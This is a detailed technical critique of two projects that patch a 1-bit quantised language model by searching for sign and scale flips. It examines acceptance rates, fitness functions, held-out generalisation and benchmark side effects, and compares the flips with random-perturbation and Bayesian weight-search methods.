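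A one-bit mantissa edit to this scale has an effect between 5 and about 2,600 times smaller than a sign flip on the same group. A sign flip changes the group's contribution to its row, c, by −2c. Reversing the top mantissa bit changes 1.28 to 1.78, which raises the scale to 0.0278 and changes the contribution from c to 1.39c, a difference of 0.39c. Reversing the lowest bit changes the contribution by less than a thousandth of c.

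Lei's factor of 2.75 doesn't apply to these edits because it is for changes to a whole matrix. Changing one group's scale alters that group's contribution relative to the others, and RMSNorm doesn't undo that.

In a GGUF file, a mantissa edit resizes the positive and negative weights of a group equally. In the MLX version, a tool that edited the scale without adjusting the stored bias would give the two weights different magnitudes. For example, raising the scale from 0.04 to 0.05 while leaving the bias at −0.02 would give weights of −0.02 and +0.03.

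## Experiments on the search: acceptance rates and effect sizes

### Random flips

Before searching for useful flips, Saravanan measured how much random flips harm Bonsai 8B. Each test flipped between 100 and 500,000 individual bits among the 5.4 billion sign bits in the MLP matrices, then computed perplexity on five sentences. The flipped bits came from all layers, from layers 16 to 24, from groups with middling scales, or from the quarter of groups with the largest scales. Perplexity changed by less than 0.02 with 100,000 flips and by less than 0.08, or under 1%, with 500,000.

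The small size of the change explains the result more simply than Saravanan's conclusion that the MLP weights are massively redundant. Half a million flips is only one bit in about 10,900. A flip changes a weight by twice its size, so flipping a random share p of the signs typically changes a matrix's output by 2√p of the output's length, which is 1.9% for p = 0.000092. A network could tolerate an error of that size in every MLP matrix even if none of its weights were redundant.

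The test left out the attention weights, the embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers) and the output layer. Together these hold about 2.75 billion weights, a third of the model, and PrismML stores them in the same low-bit format. Five sentences would be a poor test of the embeddings anyway, because they contain a tiny fraction of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model uses a token's embedding only when that token is in the text.

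A small test can also miss rare failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a study of models with eight-bit weights, reports 1,000 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random. Perplexity rose above 100 in 3.4% of the trials on an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B, and reached about 32,500 in the worst trial. Saravanan would have four trials at 500,000 flips, with one run for each way of drawing them, and four trials with that failure rate would show no failure 87% of the time. Eight-bit weights are more vulnerable because flipping the top bit can turn a weight near zero into one of the largest in its matrix, whereas a sign flip in Bonsai never changes a weight's magnitude. Catastrophic failures are probably rarer in Bonsai, but Saravanan's test is too small to estimate their rate.

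### How often the search keeps a flip

Helpful flips turned out to be common. Benjamin's search on Bonsai 8B kept between 27.0% and 46.9% of the group flips it tried, depending on the area:

| Area, in the order searched | λ | Flips tried | Acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 1.5 | 1,000 | 46.9% | 44–50% |
| Following instructions | 1.0 | 1,000 | 41.4% | 38–44% |
| Tool calling | 1.0 | 500 | 46.6% | 42–51% |
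| Mathematics | 2.0 | 200 | 27.0% | 21–34% |
| Coding | 0.75 | 200 | 34.0% | 28–41% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts alone and assume that the trials are independent, which isn't quite true because the search keeps changing the model.

The length of the search fits the differences in acceptance rate better than the penalty λ does. The three searches with at least 500 trials all kept more than 41% of flips, while the two with 200 trials kept 34% or less. Coding had the lowest λ and one of the lowest acceptance rates, while editing had twice that λ and the highest rate. These rates don't show that editing is easier to improve than mathematics, because Benjamin's post-hoc settings differed between areas and each search could affect the next.

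Longer searches should accept a larger share of the flips they try. About half of all small flips should raise an average of logit gaps, and the penalty for harming controls lowers that share mostly at the start. At that point every control is exactly at its baseline, so any fall reduces the fitness, while a rise has no effect on it. If each accepted flip moves a control up or down at random, then after 25 of them a typical control is about five times one flip's effect away from its baseline. A control well above its baseline can fall a little without reducing the fitness. For a control well below, a fall reduces the fitness exactly as much as an equal rise increases it. In both cases the fitness changes in proportion to the effect of the next small flip, so about half of such flips should raise it.

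The earlier estimate of 32%, for one control at its baseline, therefore applies to the first flips of a search, and the rate should drift towards 50% as the search continues. The rates in Benjamin's longer searches were closer to 50%. The order of the searches or the choice of prompts could also have produced this pattern, and plotting the acceptance rate against the trial number within each search would help distinguish these explanations.

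### What a high acceptance rate means

Bankai's row flips are bigger steps, and the search kept fewer of them: 36% for arithmetic, 23% for the first calculus patch and 31% for the calculus patch with 60 target probes. Mathematicians have studied the same trade-off in the (1+1)-evolution strategy, which makes one random change to a list of continuous numbers and keeps the better of the two versions. According to *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022), the probability that a change helps is approximately

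P(success) ≈ Φ(−σ̄ / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ̄ is the step size, measured relative to the slope and curvature of the function. A σ̄ of 0.1 gives 48%, a σ̄ of 1 gives 31%, and a σ̄ of 2 gives 16%. The result covers smooth, bowl-shaped functions, so it applies to sign flips only by analogy, but the direction agrees with what the two projects found.

A high acceptance rate isn't a sign of a good search. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains that very small steps succeed about half the time but gain very little with each success, while very large steps rarely succeed. A common compromise is the one-fifth success rule, which enlarges the steps whenever more than 20% of them succeed. All five of Benjamin's searches exceeded that rate, some by a wide margin, so following the rule would have meant flipping several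 groups at a time.

Benjamin interprets the rates differently, as evidence of "navigable degeneracy". Degeneracy means that many settings of the signs give almost the same general performance. It is navigable if a simple search can move among those settings towards better answers on a chosen task. Benjamin claims that this is a property of the trained model, not something that a search using the fitness function would find anywhere.

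### The control with randomised weights

To test this, Benjamin compared the trained Bonsai 1.7B with a version with random weights. The search accepted 46.8% of flips on the trained model and 16.8% on the randomised one, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

This rules out the simplest alternative, that the fitness function alone guarantees a rate near one half, because the randomised model would then have come close to that rate too. In the randomised model, either the effects aren't small, linear and balanced enough for the one-half argument to hold, or the penalty matters much more.

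However, the trained model's rate is no higher than the argument predicts. It is slightly below one half. The number that needs explaining is 16.8%, and there are at least two explanations that don't involve a supply of helpful flips in the trained model:

- The same flip may be a bigger step in a random network. In the formula above, a rate of 46.8% corresponds to a σ̄ of about 0.16 and a rate of 16.8% to about 1.9. A random network has no particular tendency to rank Paris above London, so the slope could be small relative to the curvature.
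- Some flips may leave the fitness exactly unchanged, because the computer rounds its results. The search counts every tie as a rejection. Ties could be more common in a random network.

If the first explanation is right, training has made the logit gaps respond smoothly to small changes in the signs. The two networks would then differ in this respect, but this is a weaker claim than navigable degeneracy, because a smooth response makes harmful flips as easy to find as helpful ones.

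Swapping the labels would separate the two readings more directly than randomising the weights, because it leaves the network and the size of the steps unchanged. The program would search the trained model again with the same controls, but with the correct and wrong tokens exchanged in every target probe, so that it looked for flips that favour wrong answers. If effects are balanced, the search should still accept about 47%. A much lower rate would suggest that the trained model's structure favours improvement. Flipping fewer weights at a time in the randomised network would also be useful. If the 16.8% rate results from steps that are too large, smaller steps should raise it towards one half, at least until rounding hides their effects.

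### One flip in 2,252

The acceptance rate counts flips that raise the fitness, however slightly. Benjamin audited 2,252 accepted flips, and all but one (99.96%) left the top prediction unchanged on every probe.

The five searches in the table kept only 1,238 flips in total, and Benjamin doesn't say in the project description where the other 1,014 came from. They may be the smaller edits in the separate scale patches, and including those would make the method look worse in the audit than it should. The difference can't be large, though, because if all 1,238 sign flips were in the audit, at most one changed a top prediction, so at least 99.92% did not.

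The typical effect of a flip was about four orders of magnitude smaller than the margin it had to overcome. Suppose the top token leads the next one by 1 and each flip changes that lead by 0.0001. Changing the prediction would take about 10,000 flips that all reduce the lead. The 469 flips in the editing patch could reduce it by at most 0.047.

Bankai's flips had much larger effects, with an average gain of about 0.01 each in the arithmetic patch. The factor of roughly 5.7 between row and group flips explains only part of the difference. Saravanan's choice of sensitive layers and high-scale rows probably explains some of the rest.

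### Fitness dilution

Benjamin blames the fitness function, which rewards changes in the gap too small to change any answer, and calls this problem fitness dilution. Averaging makes it worse because a gain counts equally on every probe. Suppose one probe has a gap of +5 and another has a gap of −0.05. A flip that raises the first gap by 0.0003 and lowers the second by 0.0001 improves the average by 0.0001. The search keeps this flip, even though it lowers the gap on the only probe that was close to being corrected.

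Dilution also affects Bankai, despite its larger flips. These are the six targets of the calculus patch:

| Prompt | Correct / wrong | Gap before | Gap after | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/dx [x^4 + 3x^2] = | 4 / 0 | +0.29 | +2.47 | 0 | 4x^3 + 6x |
| The second derivative of x^4 is 12x^ | 2 / 3 | −0.23 | +0.80 | 12x^3 | 12x^2 |
| d/dx [e^(2x)] = | 2 / 6 | +4.06 | +4.69 | 6e^(2x) | not reported |
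| The integral of x^2 dx = | 1 / 2 | −1.68 | −1.18 | 2/3 x^3 | still wrong |
| Is 97 prime? Answer: | Yes / No | −1.43 | −1.22 | No | still wrong |
| sin(pi/6) = | 1 / 0 | −0.39 | −0.51 | 0.523 radians | not reported |

The patch raised the gaps by 4.43 in total, more than the 0.23 + 1.68 + 1.43 + 0.39 = 3.73 needed to bring all four negative gaps up to zero, but it corrected only one of the four rankings. Nearly two thirds of the increase went to the two prompts whose gaps were already positive. The flips that raised those gaps might not have raised the others, but the fitness function didn't favor flips that could.

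### Concentrating on the decision boundary

Benjamin's remedy is a fitness function that gives most of the weight to probes close to the decision boundary. The project description gives no formula, but names focal loss as the inspiration. Focal loss was developed for training networks to detect objects in images. It multiplies the usual penalty for an example, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its usual penalty, so training concentrates on examples the network hasn't learned.

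Focal loss still gives nearly full weight to an example that the network gets badly wrong. A boundary-concentrated function has to reduce that weight as well, because small flips can't rescue such an example. One simple way to do both, offered here only as an illustration, would be to weight each change in a gap by

w = e^(−|G| / τ),

where G is the probe's starting gap and τ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With τ = 0.5, the second derivative, the polynomial derivative and the sine in the table would receive 36%, 32% and 26% of the total weight. The integral, the prime and the exponential would share the remaining 5% or so. Under a plain average each of the six gets 17%.

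Benjamin used the boundary-concentrated function on Bonsai 1.7B with two target prompts, one asking the model to extract a legal clause from a text and the other a medical dosage. The unedited model copied text instead of extracting the answer. The resulting 13 KB patch moved both probes across the boundary and visibly changed the generated text on both prompts. Tests on unseen prompts are needed to show whether the patch taught the model to extract answers in general.

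A patch of this size probably contains between 200 and 1,100 flips, depending on how the file stores each address. If each flip's effect were four orders of magnitude smaller than the margin, even 1,100 flips would have covered only about a tenth of the margin. Either the two probes must have started unusually close to the boundary, or the new fitness function must have found flips with much larger effects. The smaller model may also have helped, since each group is a larger share of it. Benjamin's comparison changes the model and the number of targets as well as the fitness function, so the function can't be credited with all of the improvement. Repeating the search on the same model and the same two prompts, with a plain average as the fitness function, would show how much of the improvement comes from the new function.

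### When the gap and the answer disagree

Bankai's larger flips changed generated answers. The calculus patch corrected the polynomial derivative and the second derivative, both of which the unedited model had got wrong in all five runs. The arithmetic patch corrected 2 + 2, which the unedited model had completed with 5. A search targeting 60 calculus probes raised the number on which the correct token outscored the wrong one from 44 to 48, without reversing any ranking that was already correct.

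The arithmetic patch failed on 7 * 8. It improved the gap enough to make 56 more likely than 54, but 54 wasn't the mistake the model was making. The model answered 320 before the patch and 64 after it. Saravanan presents this as a basic limitation of optimising for pairs of tokens.

The probe may have been even further from the real question. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so 56 and 54 would each be two tokens, starting with the same 5. If Bonsai 8B does the same, Bankai can't have compared the first digits, because the gap would have been zero. It may have compared the last digits, 6 and 4, at the point where the answer should begin with 5. Raising the score of 6 there would favour an answer that starts with 6, as 64 does.

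Even among the successful corrections, the gap doesn't closely track the model's answer. Saravanan calls 2 + 2 a clean fix in both the probe and the generated text, but its gap was already +0.07 before the patch, when the model was answering 5. The polynomial derivative had a positive gap too. On the derivative of e^(2x), the gap meant 2 was about 58 times as likely as 6, but the model still answered 6e^(2x). One likely reason is that the model often generates a space or some other token before the digit, and the scores change between the two steps. In that case, the answer doesn't change where the gap at the probe's position is zero, and a fitness function that concentrates on that point could be optimizing the wrong quantity.

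Adding one space to the end of the question about 97 changed the unedited model's answer from No to Yes. The calculus search had failed to produce this change in 300 trials.

### Larger flips do not simply add up

Saravanan also applied the arithmetic and calculus patches together. They have no rows in common, so if their effects were linear, the combined change in each gap would be the sum of the separate changes. The measured gaps were quite different:

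| Prompt | No patch | Arithmetic patch | Calculus patch | Both, if effects added | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 * 8 | −0.31 | +1.35 | +0.08 | +1.74 | +0.31 |
| 2 + 2 | +0.07 | +1.58 | −0.05 | +1.46 | +0.10 |
| Polynomial derivative | +0.29 | −1.59 | +2.77 | +0.89 | +0.19 |
| Second derivative | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.28 | +0.93 | −0.66 |

All four gaps with both patches applied were between 0.7 and 1.6 lower than the sum of the separate effects predicts. On the second derivative, each patch helped by itself, but the two together made the gap worse than with no patch. Saravanan attributes the weaker results to the patches partly cancelling each other. That explanation fits the polynomial derivative but not the second derivative, where both separate effects were positive.

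The calculus patch's own results also differ between experiments. It gave gaps of +2.47 and +0.80 on the two derivatives when Saravanan first tested it, and +2.77 and +0.28 in this experiment, although the starting gaps were the same. Saravanan does not explain the difference. Even if these gaps are uncertain by half a point, the combined patch's shortfalls are larger.

About 70 row flips together are therefore too large a change for the linear approximation to hold. The search avoids this problem while building a patch because it tests each flip with the earlier ones already applied, but anyone who combines two finished patches would have to test the combination.

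## Tests on unseen prompts and standard benchmarks

A patch also has to work on prompts that the search never used. The search keeps flips because they raise the average gap on its own probes, so a gain there is almost guaranteed. Testing the model on new questions can show whether it has become better at calculus or only at six calculus questions. Both projects ran such tests.

### Bankai on new calculus questions

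Saravanan tested the calculus patch from the six-probe search on 90 new prompts, 15 variants of each of the six original questions, with different polynomials, primes and angles or different wording. The patch corrected 2 answers and spoiled 5. Saravanan concluded that a patch built from six probes memorises them, and searched again with 60 probes, ten for each type of question. On 30 further prompts, the new patch corrected 4 answers and spoiled none.

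An answer counts as right in both tests if the logit gap is positive:

| | Patch from 6 probes | Patch from 60 probes |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | 90 | 30 |
| Right before the patch | 62 (69%) | 13 (43%) |
| Right after the patch | 59 (66%) | 17 (57%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 2 of 28 (7%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| 95% interval | 2–23% | 10–47% |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 of 62 (8%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
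| 95% interval | 3–18% | 0–23% |
| Exact paired test | p = 0.45 | p = 0.125 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, calculated here from the counts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends them for small tests because the usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, makes the error bars too narrow. For 0 spoiled answers out of 13, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the patch never spoils an answer.

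The paired test uses only the answers that changed. If the 60-probe patch had no tendency to help or harm, each of the four changed answers would be equally likely to be a correction or a loss. The probability of four corrections would then be (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Four losses would be equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing model scores, uses when fewer than 25 answers differ. Six corrections and no losses would have given a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

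This sample supports the claim that the 60-probe patch probably does more good than harm on questions of these six types, but it is too small to support Saravanan's claim that the earlier patch's collateral damage is "eliminated entirely". If the 60-probe patch made right answers wrong at the earlier rate of 5 in 62, it would still have about a one in three chance of leaving all 13 right answers unchanged.

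The two patches were also tested on different questions. The unpatched model got 57% of the 30 prompts wrong and 31% of the 90, so a larger share of its answers to the 30 could improve and a smaller share could get worse. Running the six-probe patch on the same 30 prompts would be a fairer comparison. Testing a patch of 93 random row flips, the same number as in the 60-probe patch, would show how many answers improve and how many get worse without any search.

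The 60-probe patch corrected 4 of the 16 probes that the model got wrong in the search set (25%) and 24% of the failures in the held-out set. These similar rates are the best evidence that the patch generalises, because a patch fitted only to the search probes should do much better on them than on new prompts. The four held-out corrections also came from four different types of question: derivatives of polynomials, second derivatives, integrals and prime numbers.

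The patch corrected none of the six failures on trigonometry and derivatives of exponentials. Saravanan suggests that row flips in the chosen layers may not be able to affect these abilities. That may be true, but chance could also explain the result. If the patch had a 24% chance of correcting each failure, regardless of question type, it would miss all six about 20% of the time.

### Two showcase answers

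In Saravanan's demonstration, the model generated answers to two held-out prompts. Without the patch, it gave 0 as the derivative of x⁷ + x and classified 113 as not prime. With the 60-probe patch, it gave 7x⁶ + 1 and classified 113 as prime.

The table's four corrections don't include the derivative because its logit gap was already positive before the patch. It was therefore scored as right from the start, although the model was answering 0. Scoring by gap can miss a real improvement like this one, and it can also show an improvement when the generated answer is still wrong, as it did for the arithmetic patch on 7 * 8. Generating full answers to all 30 prompts, with and without the patch, would take little computing time and would measure what a user sees.

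The prime-number result has a different weakness. Saravanan describes the numbers in these probes as primes, so the correct answer is always Yes. A patch could pass by making the model more likely to answer Yes to any question of the form "Is N prime?", and the model would then be wrong about composite numbers such as 111 and 117. Including composites among the probes would catch this. Integrals of simple powers have a similar problem, since their coefficients, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, all start with the same digit. The polynomial derivatives are more convincing, because the model had to produce an exponent and a coefficient that depended on the question.

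### Neagari on new extraction prompts

Benjamin's test was larger and used generated text. The 13 KB patch for Bonsai 1.7B came from a search on only two prompts, one legal and one medical. Benjamin then wrote 100 new prompts with the same structure but different content, 20 in each of five areas. Each response counted as a pass if the model extracted the requested item, a copy if it repeated the source text, or a partial success.

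Before the test, Benjamin decided that the patch would count as having taught a general ability to extract only if it turned at least 20% of the copies into passes. It turned 6 of 78 (7.7%) into passes, with a 95% interval of 3.6% to 15.8%, which is entirely below the threshold. The patch also turned one of the model's 20 original passes into a copy.

| Area | Copied before the patch | Corrected by the patch | Rate |
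|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Medical | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| API documentation | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Code | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Logs | 19 | 0 | 0% |

All six corrections were in the two areas that the search had used. If they had fallen at random among the 78 copied responses, this would have happened only about 0.3% of the time, so the patch's effect is almost certainly concentrated in those areas. In the other three areas, none of the 47 copied responses was corrected, which gives an interval of 0 to 8% for the correction rate.

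Benjamin interprets the result as memorisation of two mappings, with some spillover to similar prompts. The patch didn't teach the model to extract text in general, but the spillover is considerable, since the patch corrected almost a fifth of the failures on unseen legal and medical texts.

Counting all passes, the model went from 20 to 25 out of 100, with six gains and one loss. The exact paired test gives p = 0.125, the same value as for Bankai's 60-probe patch. Saravanan presents the Bankai result as generalisation, while Benjamin presents this one as a failure to generalise. Their conclusions differ largely because their tests addressed different questions.

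### Why the projects reached different conclusions

All 30 of Bankai's held-out prompts were of question types already used in the search, so the comparable figure for Neagari is its rate in the legal and medical areas, 6 of 31 (19%). The interval for that rate, 9% to 36%, overlaps most of Bankai's, 10% to 47%. Bankai's held-out set had no counterpart to Neagari's three unfamiliar areas, such as questions on probability or algebra. The evidence so far suggests that both methods can affect prompts similar to those used in the search, but only Neagari measured how far the effect extended.

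Several other differences make the results hard to compare:

- **Probes.** Bankai's search used 60 probes of six types, while Neagari's focused search used two. More varied probes should make it harder for a flip to score well by exploiting one prompt's wording. Saravanan's two calculus searches point in this direction, though not conclusively.
- **Model size.** Bonsai 8B may already have most of what it needs to differentiate a polynomial, so that a small push brings out the right answer. Bonsai 1.7B has less to draw on.
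- **Task.** In Bankai's test, the patch only had to reverse the order of two tokens. A successful extraction takes a whole series of correct tokens, although one early choice may decide whether the model starts copying.
- **Scoring.** A gap that rises from −0.01 to +0.01 counts as a correction in Bankai's test, even if neither token is the one the model would generate.

The fitness functions also differed. Benjamin used the boundary-concentrated version to avoid fitness dilution, which may have fitted the patch more closely to its two prompts. Repeating the Neagari search with 60 extraction prompts from all five areas would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of probes.

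Both projects also leave out the uncertainty from the search itself, which draws its candidates at random and would produce a different patch on a second run. The intervals and p-values describe how a particular patch might do on more prompts of the same kind, but not how often the search would find a patch that good. Estimating that would require running the same search perhaps ten times and testing all ten patches.

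### Neagari on standard benchmarks

A patch may also change behaviour that has nothing to do with its targets. To check, Benjamin ran Bonsai 8B on four standard benchmarks with and without Neagari's patches, using the same prompts, software and scoring. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. GSM8K contains school-level word problems in mathematics, MMLU-Redux has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and MuSR asks for conclusions from long stories. The last column gives the scores that PrismML published for the unpatched model:

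| Benchmark | Questions | Unpatched | Patched | Change in points | PrismML's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 77.63% | 77.82% | +0.19 | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 85.29% | 86.05% | +0.76 | 88% |
| MMLU-Redux | 14,042 | 55.63% | 55.60% | −0.03 | 65.7% |
| MuSR | 250 | 55.2% | 55.2% | 0.00 | 50% |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The IFEval gain is a single prompt. The largest change is on GSM8K, with p = 0.110 and a 95% interval from −0.08 to +1.60 points. The patched model solved ten more GSM8K problems overall, and the interval and p-value are both consistent with 21 answers changing from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong.

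The GSM8K gain could be real, since one of the five patches targeted mathematics. But across four independent benchmarks with no real effects, at least one p-value of 0.11 or lower would occur about 37% of the time. The interval is more informative as a limit on harm, because it includes only small losses on school mathematics. It also excludes gains of more than about 1.6 points.

Benjamin's table lists 14,042 questions for MMLU-Redux, but that benchmark has 5,700. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, built it by having experts check 100 questions from each subject of the original MMLU for errors. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, so Benjamin most likely ran that test and mislabeled it. That might account for some of the ten-point difference from PrismML's score. It doesn't affect the comparison between the patched and unpatched models, because both answered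 the same questions. The change of −0.03 points is about four questions.

MuSR is the weakest of the four tests. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes 756 problems: 250 murder mysteries, 256 about where people think an object is, and 250 about assigning people to tasks. Benjamin's 250 could be either of the two sets of that size or a sample from all three. If they were the murder mysteries, which have two suspects each, guessing would score 50%. The model's 55.2% would then be hard to distinguish from guessing, and the score couldn't fall much even if a patch damaged the ability being tested.

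### Bankai on 50 word problems

Saravanan checked the 60-probe patch for side effects on 50 GSM8K problems. The unpatched model got 11 right (22%) and the patched model got 14 (28%). PrismML's published score for the unpatched model is 88%, which would be about 44 of the 50 problems.

Saravanan attributes the low score to the prompt format, the length limit and the way the program extracted answers. The program stopped each response after 400 tokens and looked for "The answer is" followed by a number, so it would mark a correct solution wrong if the solution was too long or ended differently. This probably explains most of the 39 recorded failures.

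The low baseline weakens the test more than Saravanan acknowledges in arguing that the comparison between the two versions is still meaningful. Only the 11 problems scored as right could reveal any harm, because the patch can't lower the score on a problem that the program already marks as wrong. A patch could also raise the score without improving the model's mathematics, for instance by making its solutions shorter.

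Even taken at face value, three extra correct answers are weak evidence. At best, the patch corrected three answers and lost none, which gives p = 0.25. If it also lost some, it must have corrected more to leave the same net gain, and the p-value would be higher. Saravanan accepts that the gain is probably noise. The result is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or some harm, so it doesn't establish that the patch is safe for general mathematics. Benjamin's GSM8K test is much stronger, but it covers a different set of patches, made of smaller flips.

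### Stacked patches

Side effects also appeared when Saravanan combined the arithmetic and six-probe calculus patches, even though their bit changes did not conflict. The patches share no rows, applying them in either order gave identical results, and removing both restored the original model exactly.

The effects on the model's answers did not combine so neatly, as the gaps for 7 * 8, 2 + 2 and the two derivatives showed. Each patch alone corrected two rankings and reversed one that had been right. The arithmetic patch made the model favour 0 over 4 on the polynomial derivative, and the calculus patch made it favour 5 over 4 on 2 + 2. With both patches, the model gained one correct ranking and lost none. Saravanan calls the combination safer but less effective, though so few changed rankings are weak evidence for that.

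As a side effect, the arithmetic patch reversed a ranking in calculus. None of its controls could detect this, and all four general-knowledge controls improved. Controls protect only the behaviour they test, and a related skill may be at greater risk than an unrelated fact.

Saravanan suggests searching for both improvements at once, so the program could reject flips that help one subject but hurt the other. Saravanan also suggests that a phone could store a library of patches and switch between them from one request to the next. This would avoid stacking because each patch would run alone, but the program would need a reliable way to choose the right one.

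### Specific answers and general skills

The search can change specific answers in generated text, including the answers to two calculus questions and two extraction prompts. There is moderate evidence that some changes carry over to closely related prompts. Neither project has shown that a patch can give a model a new general skill. Neagari's patch corrected none of the 47 failures in unfamiliar areas, which is evidence that it did not give the model one.

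Saravanan and Benjamin searched for improvements in mathematics, editing, following instructions, tool use, coding and text extraction, and the benchmarks measured similar abilities. They did not test for effects on safety, such as a patch making Bonsai comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, or a patch meant for mathematics accidentally changing what it refuses. A model could keep its GSM8K score and still respond differently to harmful requests.

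## Comparison with other ways of changing weights after training

Random edits can also improve models with 16-bit weights, and the evidence for this comes from full answers instead of logit gaps. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to every weight of a pretrained model at once and counted how often this made the model better at a task.

### Random guesses around ordinary weights

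Their measure, solution density, is the probability that a random change raises a score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P( score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m ).

Here θ is the full list of weights, and ε adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 to each weight. This measure is more demanding than Benjamin's acceptance rate, which counts even the smallest gain in fitness, because a change must correct many answers to raise accuracy by the five-point margin.

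In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, solution density rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola describe useful changes as rare near a small model but forming a "thicket" around a large one. Part of this trend may come from using the same σ for every model. If a small model is more sensitive to noise, the same σ is effectively a bigger step for it, and bigger steps succeed less often.

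Gan and Isola scored 500 random weight changes on seven tasks in mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this specialisation was stronger in larger models. Bankai's arithmetic patch fits this pattern, since it reversed a correct ranking in calculus.

Gan and Isola also trained a small network to continue curves, and the results are relevant to Benjamin's control with random weights. Noise hardly changed the shape of the untrained network's predictions, but once the network had been trained on several kinds of curve, noise produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a straight line well. If flips in a randomised Bonsai also have almost no effect, exact ties would explain the 16.8% acceptance rate better than steps that are too large, although a toy network is weak evidence about a language model.

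Gan and Isola used these findings to build RandOpt, a method that tries up to 5,000 random changes, scores each on a small set of problems and keeps the best 50. The 50 edited models then answer each new question by majority vote. On models with up to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two gradient-based reinforcement-learning methods, with the same amount of training computation. RandOpt had an advantage in the main comparison, because PPO and GRPO gave only one answer per question, without a vote. Gan and Isola also attribute part of the improvement to better-formatted answers.

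### The same guess with signs

Flipping the sign of a binary weight with a scale of 0.02 changes it by 0.04. The weight can't change by a smaller amount, such as 0.001, but the number of flipped signs still controls the total size of a random change.

Noise with σ = 0.001 gives an average squared change of 0.001² = 0.000001 per weight. Flipping a random share p of the signs gives p × 0.04² = 0.0016p. The two are equal when p = 0.000625, or one sign in 1,600. In Bonsai 8B's MLP matrices, that would be about 3.4 million flips, nearly seven times as many as in Saravanan's largest random test.

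Saravanan measured only the average harm from random flips. Scoring perhaps 1,000 random masks of this size on a few hundred problems would show whether a binary model has a thicket around it too. The masks would take very little storage, because a program can regenerate each one from its random seed. Two bytes can record which of 5,000 guesses scored best, compared with 864 bytes for Bankai's arithmetic patch. Removing the mask would also restore the model exactly, whereas adding noise to a 16-bit weight and subtracting it again can leave a rounding error.

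### One good model instead of fifty

RandOpt's vote multiplies the computation needed for each answer by 50. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, therefore looked for one good model. They cite results for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 in which keeping only RandOpt's best candidate lowered the score from 76.4 to 67.9 on GSM8K and from 59.7 to 48.5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems.

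The search itself also takes a lot of computation. Scoring 5,000 candidates on 200 problems requires generating a million solutions, each hundreds of tokens long, whereas Bankai's arithmetic search needed about 2,000 measurements of a single token. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, increasing the number of candidates from 200 to 5,000 raises the best score only from about 2.7 to about 3.7 standard deviations above the average.

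Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict which candidate is worth testing next. It can't do this over billions of separate weights, so Cendra and colleagues drew 64 random directions in weight space and searched only for combinations of these directions and a step size. They tested 200 candidates and compared the best one with the best of RandOpt's 1,000:

| Task and model size | Unedited | RandOpt, 1,000 candidates | Bayesian, 200 candidates |
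|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 0.35% | 6.81% | 9.34% |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.20% | 14.60% | 15.05% |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.54% | 18.89% | 19.71% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.80% | 43.99% | 43.92% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.49% | 66.13% | 67.78% |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.00% | 39.80% | 40.43% |

Countdown asks the model to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The difference between the two searches is clearly larger than the variation between runs only in the first Countdown row. The gain is therefore in efficiency, since one search reaches similar quality with a fifth of the candidates.

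On MATH-500, both searches ended slightly below the unedited model, although the Bayesian search had raised the score on the problems it used for selection from 58.00% to 63.75%. Some of this overfitting is unavoidable when a search picks the top score. For a model that gets 79% of problems right, the score on a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Among 200 equally good candidates, the luckiest could therefore appear up to 2.7 × 2.9 ≈ 8 points better than it is. Cendra and colleagues found a gap of about eight points at the top of their ranking on GSM8K.

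With 1,000 selection problems instead of 200, the worst run's score on GSM8K rose from about 68.2% to 70.6% and the best run's from 71.0% to 73.5%. This supports Saravanan's decision to move from 6 calculus probes to 60, and suggests that 60 is still a small number.

### Evolution strategies, and why voting on signs fails

RandOpt discards nearly all its candidates. An evolution strategy also draws random changes, but it combines them all into one step:

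new θ = θ + η × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Pε_P) / (Pσ).

P is the number of candidates, called the population, F is each candidate's score relative to the average, and η sets the step length. The sum moves the weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly, so it approximates a gradient without computing one. In Gan and Isola's experiments, RandOpt mostly matched or beat the baselines, which included evolution strategies with a 50-answer vote. Cendra and colleagues describe a method called EGGROLL that reduces the computation per candidate enough to allow populations in the hundreds of thousands.

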